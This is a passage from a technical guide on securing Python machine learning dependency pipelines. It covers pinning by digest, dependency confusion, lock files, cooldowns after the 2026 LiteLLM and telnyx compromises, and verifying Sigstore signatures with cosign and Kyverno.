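The digest determines which image the machine downloads, while the tag is there so that readers can see the version. The guide also pins the image that supplies uv by tag and digest.

A base image's digest covers everything already in that image, including system libraries that no Python lock file lists, but not what the build adds afterwards. If the next line of the build file is `pip install litellm`, pip resolves LiteLLM afresh each time that line runs. LiteLLM listed people who had built images this way during the attack among those at risk. To pin the added packages, the team has to copy the lock file into the image and install from it. The finished image has its own digest, which the team can use to make sure all its training or serving machines run the same software.

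Build systems also run actions, the ready-made steps like trivy-action, whose version tags attackers moved in March. A commit hash is safer than a tag because nobody can point it at different code. In the government guide, the line that installs uv reads as follows, again shortened:

```
uses: astral-sh/setup-uv@fac544c0…  # v8.2.0
```

The build system ignores the comment after the #, so a reviewer needs to check that the hash belongs to version 8.2.0. A workflow that had pinned trivy-action to a genuine commit before 19 March would have kept fetching that commit after the attackers moved the tags.

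Pinning an action doesn't necessarily pin what the action downloads. The setup-uv action downloads another program, uv, so the guide also specifies uv version 0.11.24. PyPI recommends Zizmor, a tool that checks GitHub workflows for insecure settings. LiteLLM adopted it after the March attack to catch unpinned dependencies.

### Dependency confusion

All of this assumes that the team locked the right package. Companies often keep private packages on their own registry, and pip's `--extra-index-url` option lets users search that registry as well as PyPI. pip then installs the highest version it finds across both. Safety's *CVE-2018-20225*, a vulnerability database entry, explains that if nobody has taken the private package's name on PyPI, an attacker can exploit this by uploading a package there under that name with a very high version number. This is called dependency confusion, and it is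 how the fake torchtriton reached PyTorch's users in 2022.

PyTorch's *Compromised nightly dependency* attributes that incident to PyPI taking precedence over other registries. The vulnerability entry gives a different rule, in which pip chooses the package with the highest version number. Under that rule, a team can't protect itself by listing its own registry first, because the order makes no difference. According to the entry, pip's behaviour is reportedly intentional and users are responsible for using the option safely.

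The most reliable fix is to give pip a single registry that the team controls. The `--index-url` option does this by replacing PyPI, whereas `--extra-index-url` adds another registry alongside it. The team's registry then serves its private packages and approved copies of public ones. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests using devpi or Artifactory to run the registry. Adding even one outside registry brings the problem back. A participant in the forum discussion *Dependency notation including the index URL* points out that a private registry can hide public packages that share a private package's name, but pip will still find them through any other registry it searches.

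The private registry also needs the right settings, because some registries forward requests for unrecognised names to PyPI. If someone deletes a private package or misspells its name, the registry may fetch an attacker's package and pass it on as if it were approved. GitLab's *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org*, a change request for its package registry, proposed turning forwarding off by default and correcting the install command on GitLab's pages, which used the unsafe option.

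Teams that can't run their own registry can still tie each package to one source. Pipenv's *Package Indexes* describes how to do this in Pipenv, another tool that makes lock files. Pipenv used to search several registries for every package, but its developers deprecated that feature because of dependency confusion. A lock file with hashes also gives some protection, because a substitute that appears after locking will have the wrong hash.

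### How much pinning helped in March 2026

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned comes from comparing downloads of the malicious versions with LiteLLM's normal traffic. PyPI counted about 119,000 malicious downloads in 152 minutes and put normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, which has 10,080 minutes:

- Malicious downloads: 119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 783 a minute
- Normal installs: 15 to 20 million ÷ 10,080 ≈ 1,488 to 1,984 a minute
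- Share: 783 ÷ 1,984 ≈ 39%, up to 783 ÷ 1,488 ≈ 53%

The arithmetic holds up, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gives LiteLLM's traffic as more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 2,200 a minute, which would lower the share to about 36%. FutureSearch's count raises it. In the first 46 minutes, it found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 1,020 a minute, which is 51 to 69% of PyPI's normal rate. (FutureSearch believed that PyPI had quarantined the package at that point, nearly two hours before the time PyPI gives, but this doesn't affect its count for those minutes.)

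Three things suggest that the true share of unpinned installs was towards the lower end. The attack took place during European working hours on a Tuesday, when LiteLLM's normal traffic was probably above its weekly average. Download counts also miss some pinned installs, because a machine that reinstalls a pinned version may use a saved copy instead of contacting PyPI. Finally, mirrors and security scanners download new releases automatically, which adds to the malicious total without anyone installing the package. Even if the share was only a third, a poisoned release could spread within minutes.

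FutureSearch's breakdown by installer fits the idea that lock files helped. pip accounted for 23,142 of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8, whereas downloads of safe versions came more often from uv, which creates a lock file by default. But uv users also downloaded the malicious version 8,901 times, so switching to uv alone wasn't enough.

The attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official container image, which LiteLLM attributes to the pinned dependencies in its requirements.txt. A copy of that file from shortly before the attack suggests that pinning is only part of the explanation. Most entries name an exact version, but 12 packages, including urllib3 and pydantic, have only a minimum version or a range, and the file has no hashes. LiteLLM itself isn't listed. The image was safe mainly because, as LiteLLM also says, it didn't use the LiteLLM packages on PyPI. If the attackers had put malware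 in urllib3 instead, an image built that day could have included the malware.

In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 to its container registries as well as to PyPI. A company that had pinned the earlier image by digest would have kept running that image until someone changed the digest.

### How a pinned pipeline can still install malware

A lock file does not protect against a release that was already malicious when the file was made. If a team had run `uv lock --upgrade` while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was the newest version, the lock file would have recorded the malicious file with its correct hash, and every machine would then have verified and installed it. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to pin dependencies with hashes in uv* warns about this and suggests excluding very recent releases. Even after the package is removed from PyPI, a machine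 using such a lock file can reinstall the malware from its own cache, so FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) told users to empty their caches.

uv has a check that helps once someone has identified the malware. With the setting `UV_MALWARE_CHECK=1`, it compares the lock file with a public database of malicious packages and stops if it finds a match. Astral's *Locking and syncing* describes the check as a preview that may change. It wouldn't have helped in the first hour of the LiteLLM attack, before anyone had reported the package.

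Lock files often omit tools that people don't usually think of as dependencies, such as LiteLLM's unpinned copy of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that it ran in a scanning job on CircleCI, the build service LiteLLM then used, while PyPI describes it as a movable reference to Trivy's GitHub action. On either account, pinning LiteLLM's Python packages would have made no difference. Within three days, the company had pinned all its GitHub actions but was still working on its CircleCI dependencies.

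The same thing happens on developers' own machines. FutureSearch's engineer received the malware through a code editor plugin that installed its own dependencies. Short Python scripts can declare their dependencies in a comment at the top, but that comment can't include hashes. Lincoln Loop's *Locking uv Script Dependencies* shows how `uv lock --script` creates a separate lock file for such a script. Machine learning notebooks that begin with a `pip install` line are another common gap.

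Some install commands ignore or rewrite the lock file. By default, `uv run` updates it whenever it no longer matches pyproject.toml. A new release on PyPI doesn't trigger an update, because uv keeps the versions it has already locked, but a developer who adds one dependency can bring in that package and its dependencies without meaning to relock anything. With `--locked`, uv reports an error instead of updating the file. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* notes that without `--no-deps`, pip can add packages that pylock.toml doesn't list. The old command `python setup.py install` is worse, since it downloads anything missing without checking it at all.

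Packages for graphics processors can create a security risk because they often come from separate registries. PyTorch uses its own addresses to publish builds for particular versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its processors. A team that adds one of these addresses with `--extra-index-url` exposes all its other packages to dependency confusion. It can avoid this by copying the builds it needs into its own registry, or by using a tool such as Pipenv to take only PyTorch from PyTorch's address.

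Such packages also differ from one machine to another. A developer who runs `pip lock` on a laptop may record a file that won't work on the training machine, or omit one that the training machine needs. Strict installation then fails, and the quickest way to get the job running is to turn the checks off. pip 26.2 made this easier by adding `--no-require-hashes`, which checks only the packages that have hashes. The option is meant for projects that combine hashed packages with local code, but it also allows pip to install an unlisted dependency without checking it. Creating the lock file on the same kind of machine that will run the job avoids the failure without weakening the checks.

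## Updating pinned dependencies without installing malware

A lock file keeps malicious new releases out of a pipeline, but it also keeps out fixes for known security holes. A team that updates immediately gets those fixes but may install malware before anyone has noticed it. Waiting a few days before installing routine releases removes most of this conflict, as long as the team can install security fixes without the delay.

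### What pinning costs when nobody updates

*Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of how vulnerabilities spread through JavaScript packages, found that nearly a quarter of packages still relied on vulnerable or outdated versions of their dependencies. It attributes this more to slow adoption of patches than to slow publication, and recommends that package developers accept a range of versions instead of pinning one.

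He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, measured what pinning costs and what it gains. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, and worked out what npm would have installed for each on five dates over a year, starting in September 2022. They did this once with each project's real version requirements and once with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version. In the simulation nobody ever updated the pins. The averages per project were:

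| | Real requirements | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that accept new releases automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning left projects with 27% more vulnerable dependencies and removed only about 1% of the opportunities for a malicious update. The reduction was small because a project can pin only its direct dependencies this way. The median GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

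In large projects, pinning even increased the number of openings. npm can install several versions of one package side by side. If a project pins one version and some other dependency needs a different one, npm installs both, and each may bring in further packages that nobody has pinned. The study's regression puts the effect of pinning on the logarithm of the number of openings at

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

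where n is the number of packages in the whole dependency tree. With 50 packages, pinning removes roughly 17% of the openings, and with 2,000 it adds roughly 13%. He and colleagues put the crossover at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients above give about 480), and 26% of the GitHub repositories were at least that large.

The study recommends lock files for applications, although its title is easy to misread as a case against them. A lock file also pins transitive dependencies, which removes the main reason for the poor result. Python installers, unlike npm, must choose a single version of each package. In such systems, He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to give little protection but do no harm beyond making version conflicts harder to resolve. Their measure also treats every package as an equally likely target, so a team that had pinned only LiteLLM would have scored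 badly but still avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases.

This drawback also applies to Python. A full lock file that nobody refreshes will accumulate known vulnerabilities at least as fast as a set of direct pins, and refreshing it may again pull in versions that are only minutes old.

### How long malicious releases stay up

A dependency cooldown is a rule that blocks package versions published less than a set time ago. The update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had already adopted it. The security argument for cooldowns became popular in November 2025, when the engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff found attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them, and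 estimated that a cooldown would cut exposure by 80 to 90%.

The attacks on AI packages in 2026 were much shorter than a week.

| Malicious releases | Time available on PyPI | Share of a three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November | under 55 minutes | 1% |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 h 43 min | 2% |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | 4% |
| telnyx, March | 3 h 42 min | 5% |

The agent-framework figure covers the time from the first upload to the point by which both versions were gone. Citing the security company StepSecurity, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* that PyPI quarantined the first version after about 31 minutes and the second after about 8. The October figure comes from LiteLLM's own account. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, puts publication at about 11:40 UTC and the freeze on PyPI at 13:23.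 Martin reports a count by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads in that period.

A machine with a three-day cooldown would easily have avoided all of these releases. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* notes that even a 12-hour cooldown would have stopped two large npm attacks, which lasted about three and four hours. A longer cooldown helps because detection is sometimes slow. The fake torchtriton package threatened PyTorch users from 25 to 30 December 2022, when many people who might have noticed it were presumably on holiday. A three-day cooldown would have expired before that attack ended, but a seven-day one would have covered it.

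Most early adopters also chose seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had set a cooldown, and none had dropped it entirely. Where they set a general delay, it was seven days in 64% of cases.

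### Setting a cooldown in uv and pip

In uv, the setting goes in the project's pyproject.toml. "P3D" is a standard way of writing "three days".

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

In pip, it goes in the user's pip.conf file:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

Relative times need uv 0.9.17 or pip 26.1. Older versions accept only a fixed date, which someone has to keep moving forward. Willison ran pip with `--uploaded-prior-to P4D` three days after releasing version 0.31 of llm, and pip installed version 0.30.

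PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine, because a project's setting doesn't apply to commands people run outside it. For uv, the machine-wide file is uv.toml, which takes the same line without the `[tool.uv]` heading. People who install command-line tools with pipx can set `PIPX_COOLDOWN=7`. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* explains that this passes the same rule to pip or uv, whichever does the installing. None of these settings covers editor extensions. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the poisoned extension behind May's theft of GitHub's repositories was available for only about 18 minutes.

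A cooldown can also make a project impossible to install if the project requires a version that is still too new. This happened to Apache Airflow, the scheduling program, when it adopted a four-day cooldown on 27 March, three days after the first LiteLLM attack. Airflow had to lower its minimum version of the pyodps package from 0.12.6 to 0.12.5.1 (Potiuk, 2026, *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution*).

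### A routine for ordinary updates

The cooldown matters most when a tool chooses versions for a new lock file. After that, strict installation gives every machine the chosen files, whatever their age. A weekly routine could run as follows:

1. Dependabot or Renovate looks for releases that have passed the cooldown and opens a pull request that updates the lock file.
2. Someone reviews the change to the lock file.
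3. A test machine with no valuable credentials and little network access installs the new versions and runs the tests.
4. Someone merges the change, and the other machines install from the new lock file. The team rebuilds its container images and records their new digests.

For the first step, Dependabot reads a file called dependabot.yml:

```
version: 2
updates:
  - package-ecosystem: "pip"
    directory: "/"
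    schedule:
      interval: "weekly"
    cooldown:
      default-days: 7
```

Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days even without the last two lines, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. Tanaka and colleagues found one project that had no delay because it had written `default` instead of `default-days`.

In the review, a package name new to the lock file deserves the most attention. When attackers took over the npm package axios in March, their versions added a dependency that installed a program for controlling the victim's machine. Missing files are another warning sign. uv's lock file lists source archives as well as wheels, so a reviewer would have noticed the source archive that Read found missing from agent-framework 1.26.1. Checking the project's source repository for a release with the same number would also have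 exposed that version. A wheel is a zip archive, so a reviewer can open it without installing it and look for a new .pth file.

Many build systems start the tests as soon as a pull request opens, so the test machine may install the new package before anyone has reviewed it. If the package contains malware, it can steal keys from that machine even if a reviewer later rejects the change. The third step should therefore run on a machine with nothing worth stealing. For a training pipeline, the tests should include a short run on made-up data, because a new version of a numerical library can change the results without causing an error.

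Some teams merge these pull requests automatically. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which third-party automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests. A cooldown makes this less dangerous, but the team still relies on strangers to find any malware within the waiting period.

### Why security fixes need a faster route

In April 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a critical SQL injection flaw in its gateway, CVE-2026-42208. SQL injection lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable gateway could read and change its database without logging in, and could obtain the credentials it managed for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. SC Media reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, and that they immediately targeted those credentials.

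If a team had a three-day cooldown and the repaired version came out with the advisory, the team's installer would have blocked the repair for 72 hours, and the gateway would have stayed vulnerable for at least 36 hours after the attacks began. With a seven-day cooldown, it would have stayed vulnerable for more than five days after they began. Sysdig, a security company that tracked the attacks, told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit vulnerabilities in 2025 and now take hours. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, and one flaw can't establish an average, but the LiteLLM case is enough to rule out using the same waiting period for every update.

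A Dependabot cooldown delays version updates but not security updates, which open immediately in response to published advisories. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that this works only if the repository has security updates turned on, along with the dependency graph and alerts they rely on. A team that sets a cooldown without checking these settings may unknowingly delay its security fixes.

The installer needs an exception too. uv can make one for a single package:

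```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
exclude-newer-package = { litellm = "P0D" }
```

The command `uv lock --upgrade-package litellm` then updates LiteLLM and leaves the rest of the lock file unchanged as far as possible. In pip, `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` lifts the cooldown for one command, but it does so for everything the command installs, including any dependencies fetched with the repaired package. Either way, the team should specify the exact version named in the advisory and remove the exception afterwards.

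A team can sometimes block a vulnerability without installing anything. For CVE-2026-42208, the maintainers told users who couldn't upgrade at once to set `disable_error_logs: true` in the gateway's configuration, which cut off the path to the vulnerable database query. This would have let a team protect the gateway while keeping its cooldown.

How quickly a team needs to install a fix depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw. A public LiteLLM gateway needed the fix within hours, but a training script that used LiteLLM only as a library ran no gateway and could have waited for the weekly update. Teams that can't tell whether an attacker can reach the flaw should probably install the fix right away, since a new release of a popular package is much less likely to be malicious than a widely known flaw is to attract attackers.

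An attacker could also use the fast route to deliver malware by presenting a poisoned release as an urgent fix. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how serious this risk is. One pointed out that anyone can file a vulnerability report, and another replied that a report draws attention an attacker wants to avoid. The second reader seems right about attackers who need to go unnoticed for a few hours, but the reviewer's checks on the new release are still worth the few minutes they take.

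### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

Cal Paterson's essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns work only because other people install new releases first and get hacked. It argues that if everyone waited three days, nobody would discover any malware until the fourth. Woodruff answers that security companies find most malware by scanning new releases and have a financial reason to do it quickly. In carlana's forum thread about the essay, he gave Trivy and LiteLLM as examples of attacks that scanners had caught without relying on victims to reveal them.

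LiteLLM is a poor example of the benefits of waiting before installing new releases. The March attack was discovered because the malware crashed a user's machine, and PyPI says reports from users sped up its response. If every user had been waiting, that crash would not have happened.

The attack on telnyx a few days later fits Woodruff's answer better. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters, and enough weight triggers a quarantine without a decision by PyPI's staff. This is what removed telnyx, but it took longer than the manual response to LiteLLM:

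| | LiteLLM, March | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |

Two cases are too few to show which method is faster in general, particularly since LiteLLM had far more users who might notice something wrong. The difference hardly matters for a team with a three-day cooldown, because scanners that took ten times as long as the telnyx reporters would still finish in 37 hours, about half that time.

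The agent-framework attack is further evidence that scanning can catch malicious releases. Few people would have downloaded the malicious versions, and the malware lacked the bug that had given LiteLLM's away, but PyPI still quarantined the first version in about half an hour, and four security companies published separate analyses. Besides, some people will always want the newest release rather than wait. Tanaka and colleagues found cooldowns in only 9% of the repositories they studied, although Dependabot's new default must have raised that share.

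Paterson proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before distributing it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers, alerting them to any release they hadn't made. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and Woodruff agrees it would be the better system. But he doubts registries can easily take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April.

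### Malware that outlasts the wait

Exposure times measured in hours come from attacks that somebody caught, so they leave out attacks that nobody has found yet. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases its three-day default partly on a review of 21 widely reported incidents, which has the same limitation. Ohm and colleagues (2020), cited by He and colleagues, found that malicious packages stayed available much longer, for 209 days on average. Both findings can be true if malicious releases of popular packages are caught within hours while those of obscure packages go unnoticed for months, but the longer figure is a reason to be careful with packages that have few users.

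Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first week, so that it causes no crashes or strange network traffic during a cooldown. People and scanners could still detect it by examining its code during that week, and they probably would have caught the LiteLLM malware this way because it was fairly conspicuous.

Some better-hidden malicious code has gone undetected for longer than any cooldown in common use. In March 2020, attackers who had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, began sending its customers a backdoor inside signed updates. It was discovered in December. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust before releasing the malicious versions. An engineer discovered them about five weeks later while investigating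 slow logins.

Very slow adoption helped against the xz backdoor because the major stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions when an engineer reported it. Avoiding the SolarWinds backdoor would have required waiting about nine months, and a team that waited that long for every release would be running software with nine months' worth of published vulnerabilities.

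## Signing software and checking the signatures

The hash in a lock file lets a machine confirm that a package is the same file someone locked earlier. As Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, the hash can't show whether that file was the right one. A signature helps by showing who produced the file, provided someone checks the signature.

### Signing with a stored key

The older way of signing uses one pair of keys for years:

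1. The publisher creates the pair and stores the private key where the release job can use it. This may be a secret setting in the build system or a key management service, which signs on request without revealing the key.
2. The publisher puts the public key somewhere users can find it.
3. For each release, the job signs the file's hash and uploads the signature.
4. The user gets the public key once, keeps it, and checks every later release against it.

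The publisher has to keep the private key secret for as long as anyone relies on it. A thief who copies it can sign anything on any machine until users stop trusting the key, and there may be no record of those signatures. Sigstore points out that recovering from a theft is hard, because the publisher must send every user a new public key and convince them that it doesn't come from the attacker. A key management service prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the release job can still request signatures from it.

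LiteLLM adopted this method for its container images after the March attack. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that LiteLLM has signed every image on GitHub's container registry since version 1.83.0-nightly with the same key. The public key is in LiteLLM's source repository, and Dholakia recommends fetching it from one fixed commit because a commit's contents can't change.

How much this protects users depends on where LiteLLM keeps the private key. In March, the poisoned Trivy scanner could read the environment that held LiteLLM's passwords for PyPI and two container registries, as Dholakia and Jaff explain. If a signing key had been there too, the attackers could have taken it and signed their own images.

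### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Keyless signing still uses a pair of keys, but the private key exists only briefly. Users check the identity of the signer, which is usually an automated workflow, and don't need to keep a public key for each project. When a release job on GitHub signs a file through Sigstore, the steps are:

1. GitHub gives the job an identity token, a short-lived statement of which repository, workflow file and branch or tag the job is running from.
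2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
5. The program sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.

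The certificate has usually expired by the time a user installs the file, but Rekor's timestamp shows that the file was signed while the certificate was valid.

With this method, the publisher has no key to guard but must control who can change or start the release workflow. To forge a signature, an attacker has to run code inside that workflow, steal an identity token before it expires, or take over an account that can edit the workflow. A forged signature also leaves an entry in the public log. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that Fulcio doesn't monitor the log of its certificates, so publishers have to check it for certificates they never requested.

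Users must also trust Fulcio to issue certificates honestly, much as web browsers trust the authorities that vouch for websites. Because the log is public, a company that records signatures for private software there reveals the names of its repositories and workflows. It can avoid this by running its own copy of Sigstore.

### Signing commits

Git can sign each commit with a stored key or through Sigstore. Missing signatures would have been a useful clue in the Trivy attack, because the original commits were signed and the forged ones were not. GitHub accepts unsigned commits unless a repository's rules forbid them, and pipelines that fetch the code don't check commit signatures unless someone sets that up too.

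A signed commit shows which key or account made a change, but not whether anyone reviewed it. Signing commits through Sigstore also reduces the signer's privacy. According to documentation that Debian distributes with one tool for doing this, the public log includes the signer's identity, which for a person is usually an email address.

### Python packages and trusted publishing

To publish a package on PyPI, a build system used to need an API token that worked until someone revoked it. Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in April 2023, replaces that token. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. At release time, the workflow sends PyPI an identity token like the one in step 1 above, and PyPI returns an upload credential that soon expires. The build system therefore has no long-lived PyPI token for malware to steal. On GitHub, a maintainer can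 also require a person to approve each release.

Trusted publishing controls who may upload a file but doesn't by itself give users anything to check. For that, PyPI added attestations, which are signed statements about individual files, in November 2024. A workflow makes them with Sigstore, and PyPI accepts two kinds:

- A publish attestation shows which trusted publisher uploaded the file.
- A SLSA provenance attestation links the file to the source commit, the build service and the build instructions.

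A file may have both a publish attestation and SLSA provenance, but GitHub's standard publishing step for PyPI creates only the publish attestation by default. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, looked up the wheel for pip 26.2.2 and found a publish attestation but no SLSA provenance.

Some registries sign packages themselves. npm, for example, signs every release with its own key, which lets users detect when a mirror has altered a file. Nesbitt notes that this doesn't help against stolen publishing tokens, because the registry signs a thief's upload just as it would a genuine one.

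### What the SLSA levels guarantee

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for how far users can trust a record of how someone built a piece of software. Its build levels are cumulative:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
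| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps | Interference from other builds, and forged records |

At level 1, an attacker can write a false record. At level 2, the attacker would have to forge the build service's signature or tamper with the build itself. Level 3 makes tampering harder. It requires that no build be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, as the attacker did to get into the Ultralytics release in 2024.

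Even level 3 does not show that the source code is safe, because the build service will build and sign whatever is in the repository. The level also applies to one package at a time, so a level 3 package can depend on packages with no provenance. Version 1.2 of the standard has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to agree to each change.

Many projects find SLSA hard to adopt. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about it, which identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles. LiteLLM was still planning to add provenance when it announced its signed images.

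### Checking who signed a container image

Anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so an attacker can easily put a valid Sigstore signature on malware, and a check that accepts any valid signature will accept it. As Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* explains, users need to know the signer's identity in advance, and projects should publish it somewhere only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation does this with a table that lists the release manager's email address and login provider for each signed release of Python.

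Cilium, a networking program for Kubernetes, signs its container images keylessly. The following command, adapted from Cilium's *Verifying Image Signatures*, checks one of them with Sigstore's tool cosign:

```
TAG=v1.13.0
REPO=cilium/cilium
cosign verify \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com \
  --certificate-identity "https://github.com/${REPO}/.github/workflows/build-images-releases.yaml@refs/tags/${TAG}" \
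  --certificate-github-workflow-repository "${REPO}" \
  --certificate-github-workflow-ref "refs/tags/${TAG}" \
  --certificate-github-workflow-name "Image Release Build" \
  "quay.io/${REPO}:${TAG}"
```

The first option specifies which service confirmed the signer's identity, in this case GitHub's build system. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* lists a different address for a person who signs by logging in to GitHub, so this command would reject a signature that a Cilium developer made by hand. The second option specifies the exact repository, workflow file and version tag. The next three options check the repository, the tag and the workflow's display name as separate fields in the certificate.

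cosign then performs four checks:

1. The signature matches the image's digest and the public key in the certificate.
2. The certificate came from Fulcio.
3. The identity in the certificate is the one in the command.
4. Rekor's log contains the signing event.

If an attacker stole Cilium's registry password and uploaded another image under the same tag, the command would fail because the new image would have no such signature. It would also fail if the attacker copied Cilium's repository to another GitHub account and signed the image there, because the identity would contain that account's name.

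When the check succeeds, cosign prints the digest of the image it checked. The team should deploy that digest, since someone could move the tag between the check and the deployment.

cosign also accepts patterns in place of an exact identity, and a loose pattern can make the check almost worthless. In one example, Sigstore accepts any signature from a project's repository. This is convenient when workflow names change, but it also accepts a signature from an obscure test workflow that more people may be able to alter. Much worse is a pattern in the reference page Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, where it serves to illustrate the format:

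```
.*github\.com/.*/.*/.github/workflows/.*
```

Used alone, it would match any workflow in any repository on GitHub, including the attacker's.

### Refusing unsigned images on a cluster

People forget to run verification commands, so a team that uses Kubernetes can have the cluster run the check whenever someone starts a container. Kyverno is a program that enforces such rules. The one below combines parts of its examples for a company that builds its images on GitHub:

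```
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-signed-images
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - operations: ['CREATE', 'UPDATE']
        resources: ['pods']
        apiGroups: ['']
        apiVersions: ['v1']
  matchImageReferences:
    - glob: 'ghcr.io/myorg/*'
  validationConfigurations:
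    mutateDigest: true
  attestors:
    - name: release
      cosign:
        keyless:
          identities:
            - issuer: 'https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com'
              subject: 'https://github.com/myorg/myrepo/.github/workflows/deploy.yaml@refs/heads/main'
        ctlog:
          url: 'https://rekor.sigstore.dev'
  validations:
    - expression: >-
        images.containers.map(image,
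        verifyImageSignatures(image, [attestors.release])).all(e, e > 0)
      message: 'image must be signed by the release workflow'
```

The `attestors` part contains the expected identity, and the expression at the end requires at least one matching signature on every image. With `mutateDigest`, Kyverno replaces the tag with the image's digest, so the cluster runs the same image that Kyverno checked. `failurePolicy: Fail` blocks the container if Kyverno is unavailable, so an attacker can't bypass the rule by making Kyverno crash.

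`Deny` is easy to miss because Kyverno's keyless example uses `Audit` instead, which records a bad image but still lets it run. Starting with `Audit` is sensible because it shows which existing jobs the rule would break, but the rule won't block bad images until the team changes it to `Deny`.

The `glob` line needs just as much care, because the rule applies only to images whose names match it. Someone could still run an unsigned image from Docker Hub unless the team adds a second rule that refuses images from other registries. The team can then copy the outside images it needs into its own registry and sign them there. This is useful for machine learning teams, whose training images often come from outside suppliers such as Nvidia and won't have the team's signature.

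Another of Kyverno's example policies rejects any image that lacks a SLSA provenance attestation signed by one particular workflow on the main branch. That would block an image built on a developer's laptop, even if the developer was allowed to upload to the registry.

### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

According to PyPI (2025), 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included an attestation, and trusted publishers made more than 20% of all uploads. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), which covered PyPI, npm, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry), reports much lower figures. Only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages had an attestation for their latest release, depending on the registry.

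The two figures measure different things. Projects that publish often account for many uploads, while PyPI's hundreds of thousands of packages include many that nobody has updated since attestations began. Neither shows what share of the packages in a typical machine learning pipeline have attestations. That share is probably higher than 6.6%, since pipelines rely mostly on active projects, but a team that refused every package without an attestation would almost certainly be unable to install its software.

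Installers rarely check the signatures that do exist. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers by placing a server between each one and its registry to add malicious code to packages in transit. Only Go's package manager verified signatures by default, though npm could with extra configuration. Ryan classed signature verification in both pip and uv as missing or incomplete. uv detected the altered packages when the project had a lock file, and pip did with a lock file and extra settings, but both relied on hashes rather than signatures.

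A Python team therefore has to check attestations in a separate step. Python Developer Tooling Handbook shows how to do this for attrs, one of the two packages in the lock file shown earlier:

```
FILE=attrs-25.1.0-py3-none-any.whl
pypi-attestations verify pypi \
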